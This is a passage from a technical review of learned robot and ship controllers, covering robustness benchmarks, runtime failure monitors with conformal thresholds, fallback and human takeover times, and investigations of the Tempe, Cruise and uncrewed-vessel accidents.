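| X-VLA | 23.4 | 89.7 | 75.7 | 88.2 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| π0.5 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
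| OpenVLA-OFT after broader training | 92.8 | 30.3 | 85.8 | 94.9 | 77.6 | 79.5 |

Changes in lighting do little harm here, but a new camera position or starting pose can make a model fail when it otherwise works almost perfectly. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same pattern across several benchmarks.

Some of the apparent robustness is misleading. OpenVLA-OFT's performance hardly dropped when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, because the model made little use of them. With a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero because it tended to carry out the original task.

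Fei and colleagues also applied pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs for each pair, and found that two changes together did more harm than expected from their separate effects. For example, if each change alone preserved 80 percent of a model's successes, the two together would preserve less than 64 percent. Meyer and colleagues' ship had a similar problem when islands and traffic were combined in Froan.

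To test broader training, Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes, which they generated with their own automated pipeline. Scores rose for all seven kinds of change, but very unevenly. The model learned to handle a moved camera, but still failed on more than two thirds of tasks when the arm started in a different pose. If all seven changes were equally common, changes to the starting pose would account for 37 percent of the model's failures before the extra training and 51 percent after it.

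The newer π0.5 does far better than π0, but broader pretraining may explain only part of the improvement. π0's own camera score rose from 13.8 to 61.0 percent in a second run, so some of the difference may come from how each team fine-tuned and tested the models. *ΔWAM* reports that its method raised the overall score of a comparable model from 51.5 to 87.8 percent without large-scale pretraining on robot data. The method trains the network to predict how the scene will change, with extra weight on changes caused by the robot's actions. What a model learns from its data may therefore matter as much as how broad the data are.

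Robustness to one kind of change does not reliably predict robustness to another. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose success rate did not fall when its instructions were reworded, and fell by less than two points with new lighting, backgrounds or sensor noise. When the camera moved, its success rate fell by 78.8 points to 9.8 percent.

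*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) found newer models fairly steady under mild changes. Across 12 tasks in simulated homes and offices, blur, new lighting and a slightly shaking image did not reduce the success of three models, and rewording the instructions lowered it by 6 to 8 points. The study did not test new camera positions. Clutter did more harm: with other objects in the arm's path, the success rate of π0.5 over the full set of 80 tasks fell from 70 to 61 percent, and the share of runs with a collision rose from 12 to 32 percent. A collision here means knocking another object out of place or pressing hard on the furniture. Measuring only the success rate would therefore miss most of the damage, because a robot can finish its task after knocking over a bottle.

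Li and colleagues also trained π0.5 on different mixtures of tidy and cluttered scenes, keeping the number of demonstrations the same. The version trained only on tidy scenes succeeded in 24 percent of cluttered ones. The version trained only on cluttered scenes succeeded in 55 percent of cluttered scenes and 67 percent of tidy ones, and the version trained on an even mixture succeeded in 50 percent of cluttered scenes and 78 percent of tidy ones. Each figure comes from 240 runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The drop from 78 to 67 percent is probably real, which suggests that training only on difficult scenes can make a controller worse at easy ones.

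Even the best models still fail often in familiar conditions. In X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the strongest of four models failed 46.1 percent of tasks in familiar simulated conditions and 65.7 percent in unfamiliar ones. The change in conditions therefore accounts for only about 30 percent of its failures in the unfamiliar ones.

These experiments support broad training only for the kinds of change that the developer thinks to include, a limit that also applies to domain randomization in ship simulators.

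### How a monitor scores a run

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn by imitation. It combines two scores and needs no examples of failure.

One score measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. Two small networks receive the policy's internal summary of what the robot observes. The first network, g, has random weights that never change. The second, f, learns to reproduce the outputs of g on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation o is the distance between their outputs,

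‖f(o) − g(o)‖

The score is small on observations like those in the successful runs, where f has learned to match g, and usually larger on unfamiliar observations, where f has not been trained to match it.

The other score measures the policy's uncertainty about which action to take. FIPER is designed for policies that choose actions partly at random, so the monitor can sample many actions from the policy for the same observation. It sorts these actions into bins and calculates their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of actions in each bin. The entropy is 0 if every action falls in one bin, about 0.7 if they split evenly between two bins, and about 3 if they spread evenly over 20.

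Römer and colleagues chose entropy over variance because a good policy may have several sensible options. If a boat can safely pass a rock on either side, half of the policy's proposals may go left and half right. These proposals have high variance but low entropy because they form two tight groups.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd image doesn't set off an alarm. It warns only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

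### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. In the simplest version, the developer records the highest score in each of n successful runs and ranks them. If the next successful run happens in the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking.

Suppose the developer has 50 runs and sets the threshold at the 46th-lowest score. A new successful run exceeds the threshold only if its score is among the five highest of the 51, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8 percent. This calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution.

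The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate a developer can guarantee. Römer and colleagues had only 10 calibration runs for each of their two real-world tasks. Even if the threshold is the highest of 10 scores, the next successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it and causing a false alarm. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1 percent requires at least 99 successful runs. The guarantee covers only successful runs in conditions like those of the calibration, so it doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any failures or keep false alarms within the limit in a new harbour.

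Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, three simulated and two real, and provoked failures by changing such things as the size of blocks or the starting shape of a rope. They compared several rules for combining the signals and setting the thresholds:

| Signals required | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
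| Both | Changes during the run, no formal limit on false alarms | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both | Changes during the run, with a formal limit | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Constant, with a formal limit | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either | Changes during the run, no formal limit | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The first row is the version that Römer and colleagues prefer. It catches nearly all failures but also flags more than a third of successful runs. Requiring both signals helps, since accepting either one at the same thresholds flags almost every run.

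In the two rows with a formal limit, monitors flagged 13 and 16 percent of successful runs, although the researchers had set limits between 1 and 10 percent. This doesn't contradict the proof, because many of the successful test runs took place in changed conditions, which the limit doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train and calibrate the monitor, and they acknowledge that the proof requires separate sets.

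The alarm times measure how soon after the start the monitor warned, averaged over the failures it caught. They do not measure how much time remained before the failure became unavoidable, which an operator needs to know.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Failures are common in robot experiments because researchers cause them on purpose. Suppose a ship's controller fails on only one passage in 1,000, and a monitor performs as FIPER did, catching 91 percent of failures and flagging 35 percent of successes. In 10,000 passages, the monitor would catch about 9 of the roughly 10 failures but also flag about 3,500 of the 9,990 successful passages, so only about one alarm in 385 would be genuine.

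For half of its alarms to be genuine, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 1,100 successful passages while still catching 91 percent of failures. Conformal calibration would need roughly 1,100 successful passages to guarantee a false-alarm rate that low, and the high threshold required would probably miss more failures.

False alarms also limit how many ships one person can supervise. If the monitor flags 35 percent of successful passages, and each flag is independent of the others, an operator with three ships will get at least one false alarm in 73 percent of cases where all three passages succeed. After a few weeks, the operator may reasonably start to doubt the alarm.

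### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

Many false alarms occur because a monitor flags inputs that are unfamiliar but not dangerous. A sailing barge may look unlike anything in a controller's training data, but it poses no danger if it is a mile away on a parallel course. Familiar inputs can also be dangerous, as when a common type of ferry fails to give way.

Römer and colleagues checked for this confusion by dividing their runs into four groups, according to whether the conditions had changed and whether the robot succeeded. On average, both of FIPER's scores were higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in changed ones. The scores therefore measure something closer to danger than to novelty. Another monitor in the comparison, which measured only how far observations were from familiar ones, flagged 76 percent of successful runs.

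FIPER's rule can miss failures because a policy can consistently choose the wrong action. Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agent, for example, ran skilfully past the coin it was supposed to collect. Similarly, a ship controller that has learned to hold its course whatever the other ship does may propose the same action every time, which gives a low entropy. FIPER would then raise no alarm, however unfamiliar the other ship's behaviour was.

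*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes an earlier monitor, Sentinel, that also needs no failure data. A robot usually plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel's first check detects erratic behaviour by looking for disagreement in the overlap. Its second check uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to judge whether the robot is making progress. This could catch a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, or the case that Vatle and colleagues' collision search could not detect, in which a ferry stops for a stationary object and waits forever.

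Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with Sentinel's plan check alone. FIPER scored 78 percent and the plan check 68 percent on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left unflagged. Guessing scores 50 percent. FIPER also warned earlier. Römer and colleagues explain that the plan check tends to treat a choice between two good options as inconsistency. The comparison leaves out Sentinel's progress check, so it doesn't show which complete system is better.

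*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. Its detector estimates the risk of failure from the current image. A second network predicts the situation after the robot carries out its proposed action, and the detector's final stage estimates the risk in that predicted situation. ReAP warns if either risk is too high. This addresses the difference between unfamiliar and dangerous situations more directly, because the monitor is trained on failures and uses the predicted result of the action. When Liu and colleagues gave the predictor actions from a different run, its performance fell, so it does use the action.

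Training ReAP requires only a label for each run saying whether it succeeded. In a failed run, the target risk rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This avoids having to mark when things went wrong, but it trains the detector to treat risk as rising even before the robot makes a mistake.

In four simulated settings, ReAP did better than FIPER on a measure that combines accuracy with how early the alarm comes, although FIPER had the higher balanced accuracy in three of them, in one case by only a tenth of a point. With the model OpenVLA, for example, FIPER scored 81 percent and ReAP 77 percent, but ReAP's alarms came far earlier.

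On a real robot, the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | FIPER, balanced accuracy | ReAP, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 51% | 71% |
| Stacking plates | 76% | 90% |
| Picking up cubes | 80% | 80% |

FIPER predicted failures in cloth folding barely better than guessing, so a monitor that works for one task may be almost useless for another. ReAP depends on which failures are in its training data and may not recognize a new kind. Ship developers can't collect real collisions to train such a monitor, but automated searches could supply some examples by finding failures in simulation.

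### Why a ship is a difficult case for fallback

Unlike a robot arm, which can usually stop and wait for help, a large ship keeps moving for a long time after its engine stops, and its rudder becomes less effective as it slows.

Stopping can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Suppose a stand-on vessel slows down because its monitor gives a false alarm. The give-way vessel may already have turned to pass behind it, expecting it to keep its course and speed as Rule 17 requires. By slowing, the stand-on vessel stays in the other ship's path.

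The IMO's draft code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) would require a ship outside its operational envelope to enter a predefined fallback state and alert its operator. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) studied what a boat should do after that alert, until a human takes over. They collected 40 harbour scenes with a fire, a diver's flag, a person in the water or an unusual sign, and drew several short paths on each image. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable, and holding position was always an option.

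The raters' consensus accepted holding position in only 45 percent of scenes. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers counted an answer of "none acceptable" as a vote for holding position. A fixed rule to stop and wait would have been wrong in more than half of these scenes, although the scenes are deliberately unusual and don't represent everyday traffic.

Christensen and colleagues then asked vision-language models to choose a path. The best model chose an acceptable path in 68 percent of scenes and took about 16 seconds. The test used only 40 scenes, so the uncertainty ranges are wide (52 to 80 percent for the model, 31 to 60 percent for holding position). The models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing what to do about it. They most often missed small objects, such as a distant swimmer or a diver's flag.

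In ten scenes with a fire, the researchers simulated the chosen paths at 1 knot. After a minute, the boat was 3.5 metres farther from the fire on average, while keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. The average gain came largely from a few scenes, including one with a gain of 19.5 metres. The researchers also ran the fallback on a real boat five times, and a remote operator took over successfully, but a person triggered each alarm and the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path. The trial shows that the steps can work together on the water, but it didn't test whether a monitor would have noticed the diver's flag.

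Sixteen seconds is acceptable for a boat moving at 1 knot, which covers about 8 metres in that time, but a container ship at 20 knots covers about 165 metres.

### How long a human takes to regain control

A remote operator who receives an alarm has to work out where the ship is, what the other vessels are doing and why the controller needs help. Christensen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on highly automated inland vessels, which suggests that takeovers can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations.

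Veitch and colleagues tested 32 people in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024). Participants did worse when they supervised three vessels, when they had 20 seconds to respond rather than 60, and when they had no decision-support system. Neither experienced navigators nor video gamers did better overall.

The times may be much longer when the person in charge isn't already watching. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Nine said they needed 5 minutes, and the longest estimate was 10 minutes. A ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles in 5 minutes. More experienced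 masters didn't report shorter times.

In the most stressful calls they remembered, the masters had on average about 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late to act, and they used 3.1 of those minutes to take control. This leaves about five minutes for the manoeuvre, but a slow response can coincide with a short deadline, so averages are a poor basis for judging safety.

These are recollections from a small, unrepresentative group. The masters also had to walk to the bridge, while a remote operator may already be at a desk. But the masters had a junior officer to explain the problem, while a remote operator taking over from software would have to rely on alarms and screens. In those most stressful situations, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as fully effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms.

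If an operator needs three minutes to take control, a ship at 20 knots travels one nautical mile in that time. The fallback must keep the ship safe until then, and for longer if the connection fails. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote operation of inland ships and concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

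The quality of the fallback also determines whether a monitor with many false alarms is worth using. In the earlier example, the monitor gave about 384 false alarms for every failure it caught. If the fallback always prevented the failure after a genuine alarm but caused an equally severe one after one in 300 false alarms, the system would cause more failures than it prevented. False alarms mainly waste time when a robot arm can stop safely, but they add risk when a ship slows unexpectedly in a traffic lane.

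### When the fallback has the wrong picture

Engineers might use a conventional planner as the fallback because its behavior isn't learned from a set of training situations, but it still depends on sensor data. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, measured how an optimization-based planner behaves as its information about the traffic gets worse.

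Researchers simulated a head-on and a crossing encounter between two ships in calm, open water, adding random errors to the other ship's measured position and running 1,000 simulations at each level of error. In the crossing encounter, the average closest distance fell from 358 metres with perfect measurements to about 330 metres once the standard deviation of the error reached 8 metres. In the head-on encounter, it fell only from 374 to about 365 metres, at errors above 15 metres. The distances also varied more from run to run, which matters because collisions happen in the worst runs.

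Løvoll and colleagues also found that the ship made more course changes of over 10 degrees as the measurement error grew. Even with perfect measurements, the planner made about seven such changes in the crossing encounter and three in the head-on one. Other crews would find so many changes hard to interpret, and Rule 8 calls for a clear manoeuvre instead. The researchers suspect that a weakness in their simplified planner is the cause.

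This experiment covers only two encounters and one simple kind of error, and the other ship never breaks the rules. Its method is useful for deciding when a fallback should start because it relates sensor data quality to the distance between the ships. A developer could set the smallest acceptable distance and work back to the largest acceptable error. The difference between the two encounters suggests that a single error limit for all traffic would be too strict in some situations or too loose in others.

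The results also show the limits of switching from a learned controller to a conventional one after an alarm. The switch may help if the learned controller was at fault, but if the radar gives the wrong positions for other ships, the conventional controller will steer by the same wrong positions. A fallback for radar errors needs another source of information, such as a second radar or an officer keeping a visual lookout.

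## Accident investigations and records of vehicles in service

Accident reports and service records cover unplanned failures, unlike experiments, in which researchers provoke failures in simulators or with boats too small to do much harm. Few such reports and records exist for vessels at sea, and none of the published accounts of collisions discussed here attributes a collision to a learned controller. The best documentation of a system's inner workings comes from cases involving road vehicles.

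### Which parts of an autonomous vessel are learned

A vessel can run without a crew and still have no learned controller. Its software must recognize what is around it and decide where to go. Engineers can use a network trained on images for the first task and written rules or a route-optimizing program for the second. For example, engineers wrote the planner for the Trondheim ferry milliAmpere 2 by hand. Cui and colleagues' 17-ton vessel steered by a learned policy, but only in an experiment.

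Makers' descriptions of vessels on the market are often too vague to show whether the controller is learned. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) covers two boats that the American shipbuilder HII tested at sea in December 2025 under a contract to develop craft for the US Marine Corps. HII credits its control system with "AI-enabled contact recognition, identification, and edge-based decision-making". Recognizing other vessels almost certainly involves a trained network. "Decision-making" could mean a learned policy or an ordinary planner that takes its list of nearby ships from that network.

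After a collision, an investigator needs the vessel's internal logs to tell whether the recognizer or the steering policy failed, because the two failures look the same from outside. If a trained recognizer misses a fishing boat and a hand-written planner then steers into it, the planner has worked as designed, and the remedy is better training images or a second sensor. New images will not help if the recognizer reports the boat correctly and a learned policy still steers into it.

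### Collisions of uncrewed vessels

The most complete investigation of such a collision concerns a research vessel with no decision-making ability. On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat hit the 15.7-foot vessel on Lake Erie, a few miles off Monroe, Michigan. The vessel was a SeaTrac SP-48 operated by a National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) laboratory. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in October 2026.

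Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the craft was in "adapted hold" mode, in which it automatically returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet from the position its remote pilot had chosen. This mode followed a single written rule that did not account for other vessels. The pilot was supposed to supply the judgement, but he was working from home and the craft's navigational cameras were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*.

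The recreational boat approached at about 20 knots. Its operator had six decades of boating experience, but only about a foot of the craft's hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves. The hull was fibreglass and probably reflected little radar signal. The craft transmitted its position by AIS, but the boat's AIS and radar were off, as the regulations allow for a boat of that size. The craft had no horn or other audible warning. The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries, and destroyed the craft.

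Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, quotes the NTSB's finding that the uncrewed vessel "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action". Investigators concluded that it had no proper lookout. They advised NOAA to match its monitoring to each vessel's actual level of autonomy, and the Coast Guard to set national standards for uncrewed vessels. No learned component was at fault, because the vessel had no system for avoiding collisions.

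The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has not yet published the conclusions of the second formal investigation, but its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) describes the accident. Shortly after noon on 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* was taking people to a turbine in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles off the English coast, when it collided with X18, a 4.58-metre uncrewed craft that was surveying the seabed. *Iceni Legend* returned to port with a damaged bow that was letting in water. X18 sank, and its wreckage is still on the seabed.

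The interim report gives facts but no causes. It mentions clear skies and a low sun, and says the investigation covers the two vessels' ability to see and communicate with each other. CHIRP, which collects confidential reports from seafarers and removes the names, may have published an account of the same accident. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a crew transfer vessel heading into the sun's reflection near a wind farm. Its crew did not see a low-lying uncrewed craft, which sank immediately after the collision. The details match so closely that this is probably the same accident, and it would be unwise to count it as a third collision. If so, glare and a low hull explain why the crew did not see X18, but not why X18 failed to keep clear or whether it was supposed to.

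Two accidents in US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025 involved faulty software. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* carries a Reuters investigation into both. In one, an autonomous boat stalled, and another hit its side and ran over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approaches at high speed and rides up on a wave just before the impact. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

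A single unnamed source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mixture of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. If the account is right, the fault lay at least partly in how the two systems communicated. Training a policy for longer in a simulator would not have exposed that fault, or the motor chip problem that slowed Batista and colleagues' waste-collecting boat.

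Outsiders could easily blame a controller for a near miss that had another cause. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes an uncrewed craft and its support vessel leaving a fuelling jetty just as many sailing vessels were entering the harbour. The yachts surrounded both, and neither could manoeuvre safely. Since the support vessel was stuck as well, better steering software would probably have made little difference, but waiting at the jetty would have helped.

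In the wind-farm and lake collisions, the uncrewed craft was the unfamiliar object. Crews are used to looking for hulls, masts and wheelhouses, and a surfboard-shaped craft a foot high has none of these. Learned controllers on larger ships will meet such craft too. A policy trained on AIS tracks has no examples of the ones that do not broadcast AIS, and an image recognizer may have been trained on very few pictures of them.

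### What the lack of blamed controllers is worth

These cases do not establish that learned controllers are safe at sea, because the controllers may not have steered enough vessels for long enough to cause a collision that someone investigated.

If all learned controllers at sea were as safe as a good crew, they might be expected to have caused 0.5 reportable collisions in total by now. The chance of seeing none would then be about 61 percent (e^−0.5). If they were twice as dangerous, the expected number would be 1 and the chance of seeing none would still be 37 percent. A record of zero collisions is therefore only weak evidence that the controllers are as safe as a good crew rather than twice as dangerous. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many miles learned controllers have steered.

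Even the total number of voyages by uncrewed vessels of all kinds is unknown. The US Coast Guard reports multiple uncrewed operations in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports without prior coordination with the responsible port authorities (*Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels*, Marine Technology News, 2026). Authorities can't count voyages they don't know about when they calculate accident rates.

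Companies also publish some figures. MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026) reports a week of trials in January 2026 in which eight 24-foot boats covered more than 4,500 nautical miles and made more than 30 autonomous harbour transits. The fleet operated more than 70 miles offshore, where there are usually few other vessels to avoid. The report doesn't give the number of close encounters, operator interventions or collisions. Without these, the mileage is some evidence of the boats' endurance but very little evidence of how well they avoid collisions.

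### Tempe, 2018

Investigators of road accidents have had better access to internal data. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo, with one human operator behind the wheel.

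The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the system registered. Its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and its lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system never lost her for long, but it kept changing its classification:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
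| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

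The predictions were wrong partly because the system stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's classification changed. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved nearly two metres sideways between 5.2 and 3.9 seconds before the impact, enough to show that she was crossing. But the system reclassified her during that time, so it treated her as a new object with no earlier positions.

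The system also assigned each type of object a typical goal. An unknown object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Whenever her classification stayed the same for a moment, the system therefore predicted that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the car.

The NTSB writes that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to its final report, the system assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from speed and direction if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. The common account that the car could not predict anyone crossing outside a crosswalk is therefore too simple. The system never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The missing goal, the unstable classification and the discarded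 positions each removed a different way of predicting her path.

#### The last 1.2 seconds

Once the system recognized the collision course, its rules for emergencies applied. Its engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this pause began.

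After the one-second delay, the system would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin slowing the car gradually. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the published speeds puts the car about 48 metres away at 2.5 seconds before impact, when it needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits. If the system had kept the woman's earlier positions and predicted her crossing by then, it could have stopped without an emergency manoeuvre, even if it still classified her as a bicycle.

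At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop within its normal braking limits. Even without the one-second pause, it would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, because braking could build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Police estimated that the car's brakes could achieve 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a far lower speed.

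Uber included the pause because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist, which could also cause accidents. A developer choosing the threshold of a runtime monitor faces the same trade-off. The engineers relied on the operator to resolve it, but the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the videos that showed whether the remaining operator was watching the road.

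Uber had also disabled another safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, whenever its own system was driving the car. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber resolved these problems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems.

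#### Training data or engineering?

The unstable classification is the only step that looks like a failure of learning. The training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles across dark roads, but the *Vehicle Automation Report* does not describe that data, so this is a guess. The other steps followed rules that people wrote: discarding old positions, assigning goals by type, pausing before braking, and not braking merely to make a collision less severe.

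Because of those rules, an uncertain classification led to a death. The system could not reliably classify the object as a vehicle or a bicycle, but it still had good measurements of the object's position. Engineers often cannot make a classifier reliable for every unusual object, but they can make the rest of the system less dependent on its output.

The situation was not especially unusual either. The median had signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there, next to a brick pattern that looked like a path. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day along about 500 feet of the road, although a nearby event probably raised the numbers. The NTSB also found that the woman's decision to cross in front of the car was unsafe and possibly due to drugs. Her impairment may explain why she didn't get out of the way, but sober people also cross between junctions.

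Uber's accident history would have given little warning of the Tempe crash. From September 2016 until then, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary one. Only two involved a test car striking something. In one, the car hit a bent bicycle-lane post that stuck out partly into its lane. The Tempe crash also involved something unusual partly in the car's path, but few engineers would have seen a fatal pattern in the earlier collision.

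After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's position history when its classification changed, removed the pause, and allowed the system to brake to reduce the force of a collision. It then replayed the recorded data through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the crash. The new version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show which change was decisive. The replay also tested the software only on the encounter that the engineers had studied most closely.

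### San Francisco, 2023

In the second road case, the driverless vehicle's perception was correct at first. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. The problem began after the impact, when the taxi's software classified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the kerb.

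Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two further errors. The taxi failed to detect where the woman was, and it miscalculated its own position. It did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it kept moving to find a place to stop. A wide-angle camera on the left side captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. Fox Business reports that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the maintenance.

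A gap in the training data could plausibly explain the failure to track the pedestrian. Pictures of pedestrians usually show people standing or walking, and seldom a pair of legs sticking out beside a car. Software that classifies collisions has a similar problem, because developers have few real collisions to train or test it on. Neither explanation is certain, and Koopman (2024) notes in an analysis of the crash that the public version of Exponent's 86-page report is redacted.

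Engineers chose to make the taxi pull over after a side impact, which is usually a good choice because a car that stops dead in traffic after a scrape may cause a second crash. But this made the taxi's next action depend on a classification that could be wrong, when moving could kill someone. The software had tracked a pedestrian directly in front of the taxi until the impact and then lost her. A simple written rule, which needs no training examples of people under cars, could have kept the taxi still until a person had confirmed where she was.

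Pulling over is a fallback, so the accident also shows that a fallback can be dangerous when the system misjudges the emergency. The taxi reached the intended safe state, but the maneuver that took it there was dangerous. A ship that automatically heads for an anchorage after hitting something would take the same kind of risk if it had hit a swimmer or a small boat that was still caught against its hull.

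The early public record of this accident was incomplete. Cruise says that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the department believed Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report to Cruise and General Motors record the department's claim that the video Cruise played covered only part of the accident. Anyone counting failures from the first accounts would have recorded that a human driver forced a driverless car into an unavoidable collision, and would have missed the part that the software caused.

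### When every vehicle has the same fault

Uber's other Volvo test cars ran the same system as the car in Tempe. Any of them could have lost track of a pedestrian in the same way, because the system discarded an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's classification. By contrast, one human driver looking away from the road does not make other drivers more likely to do so.

In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its software treated dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but staff could not keep up with the requests, and the waiting taxis added to the congestion.

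Requesting confirmation is sensible when one traffic light fails, and it probably worked well for years. The power cut caused trouble because many taxis requested confirmation from the same group of people at once. Testing a single car at a single dark junction could not have shown this, however often the test was repeated.

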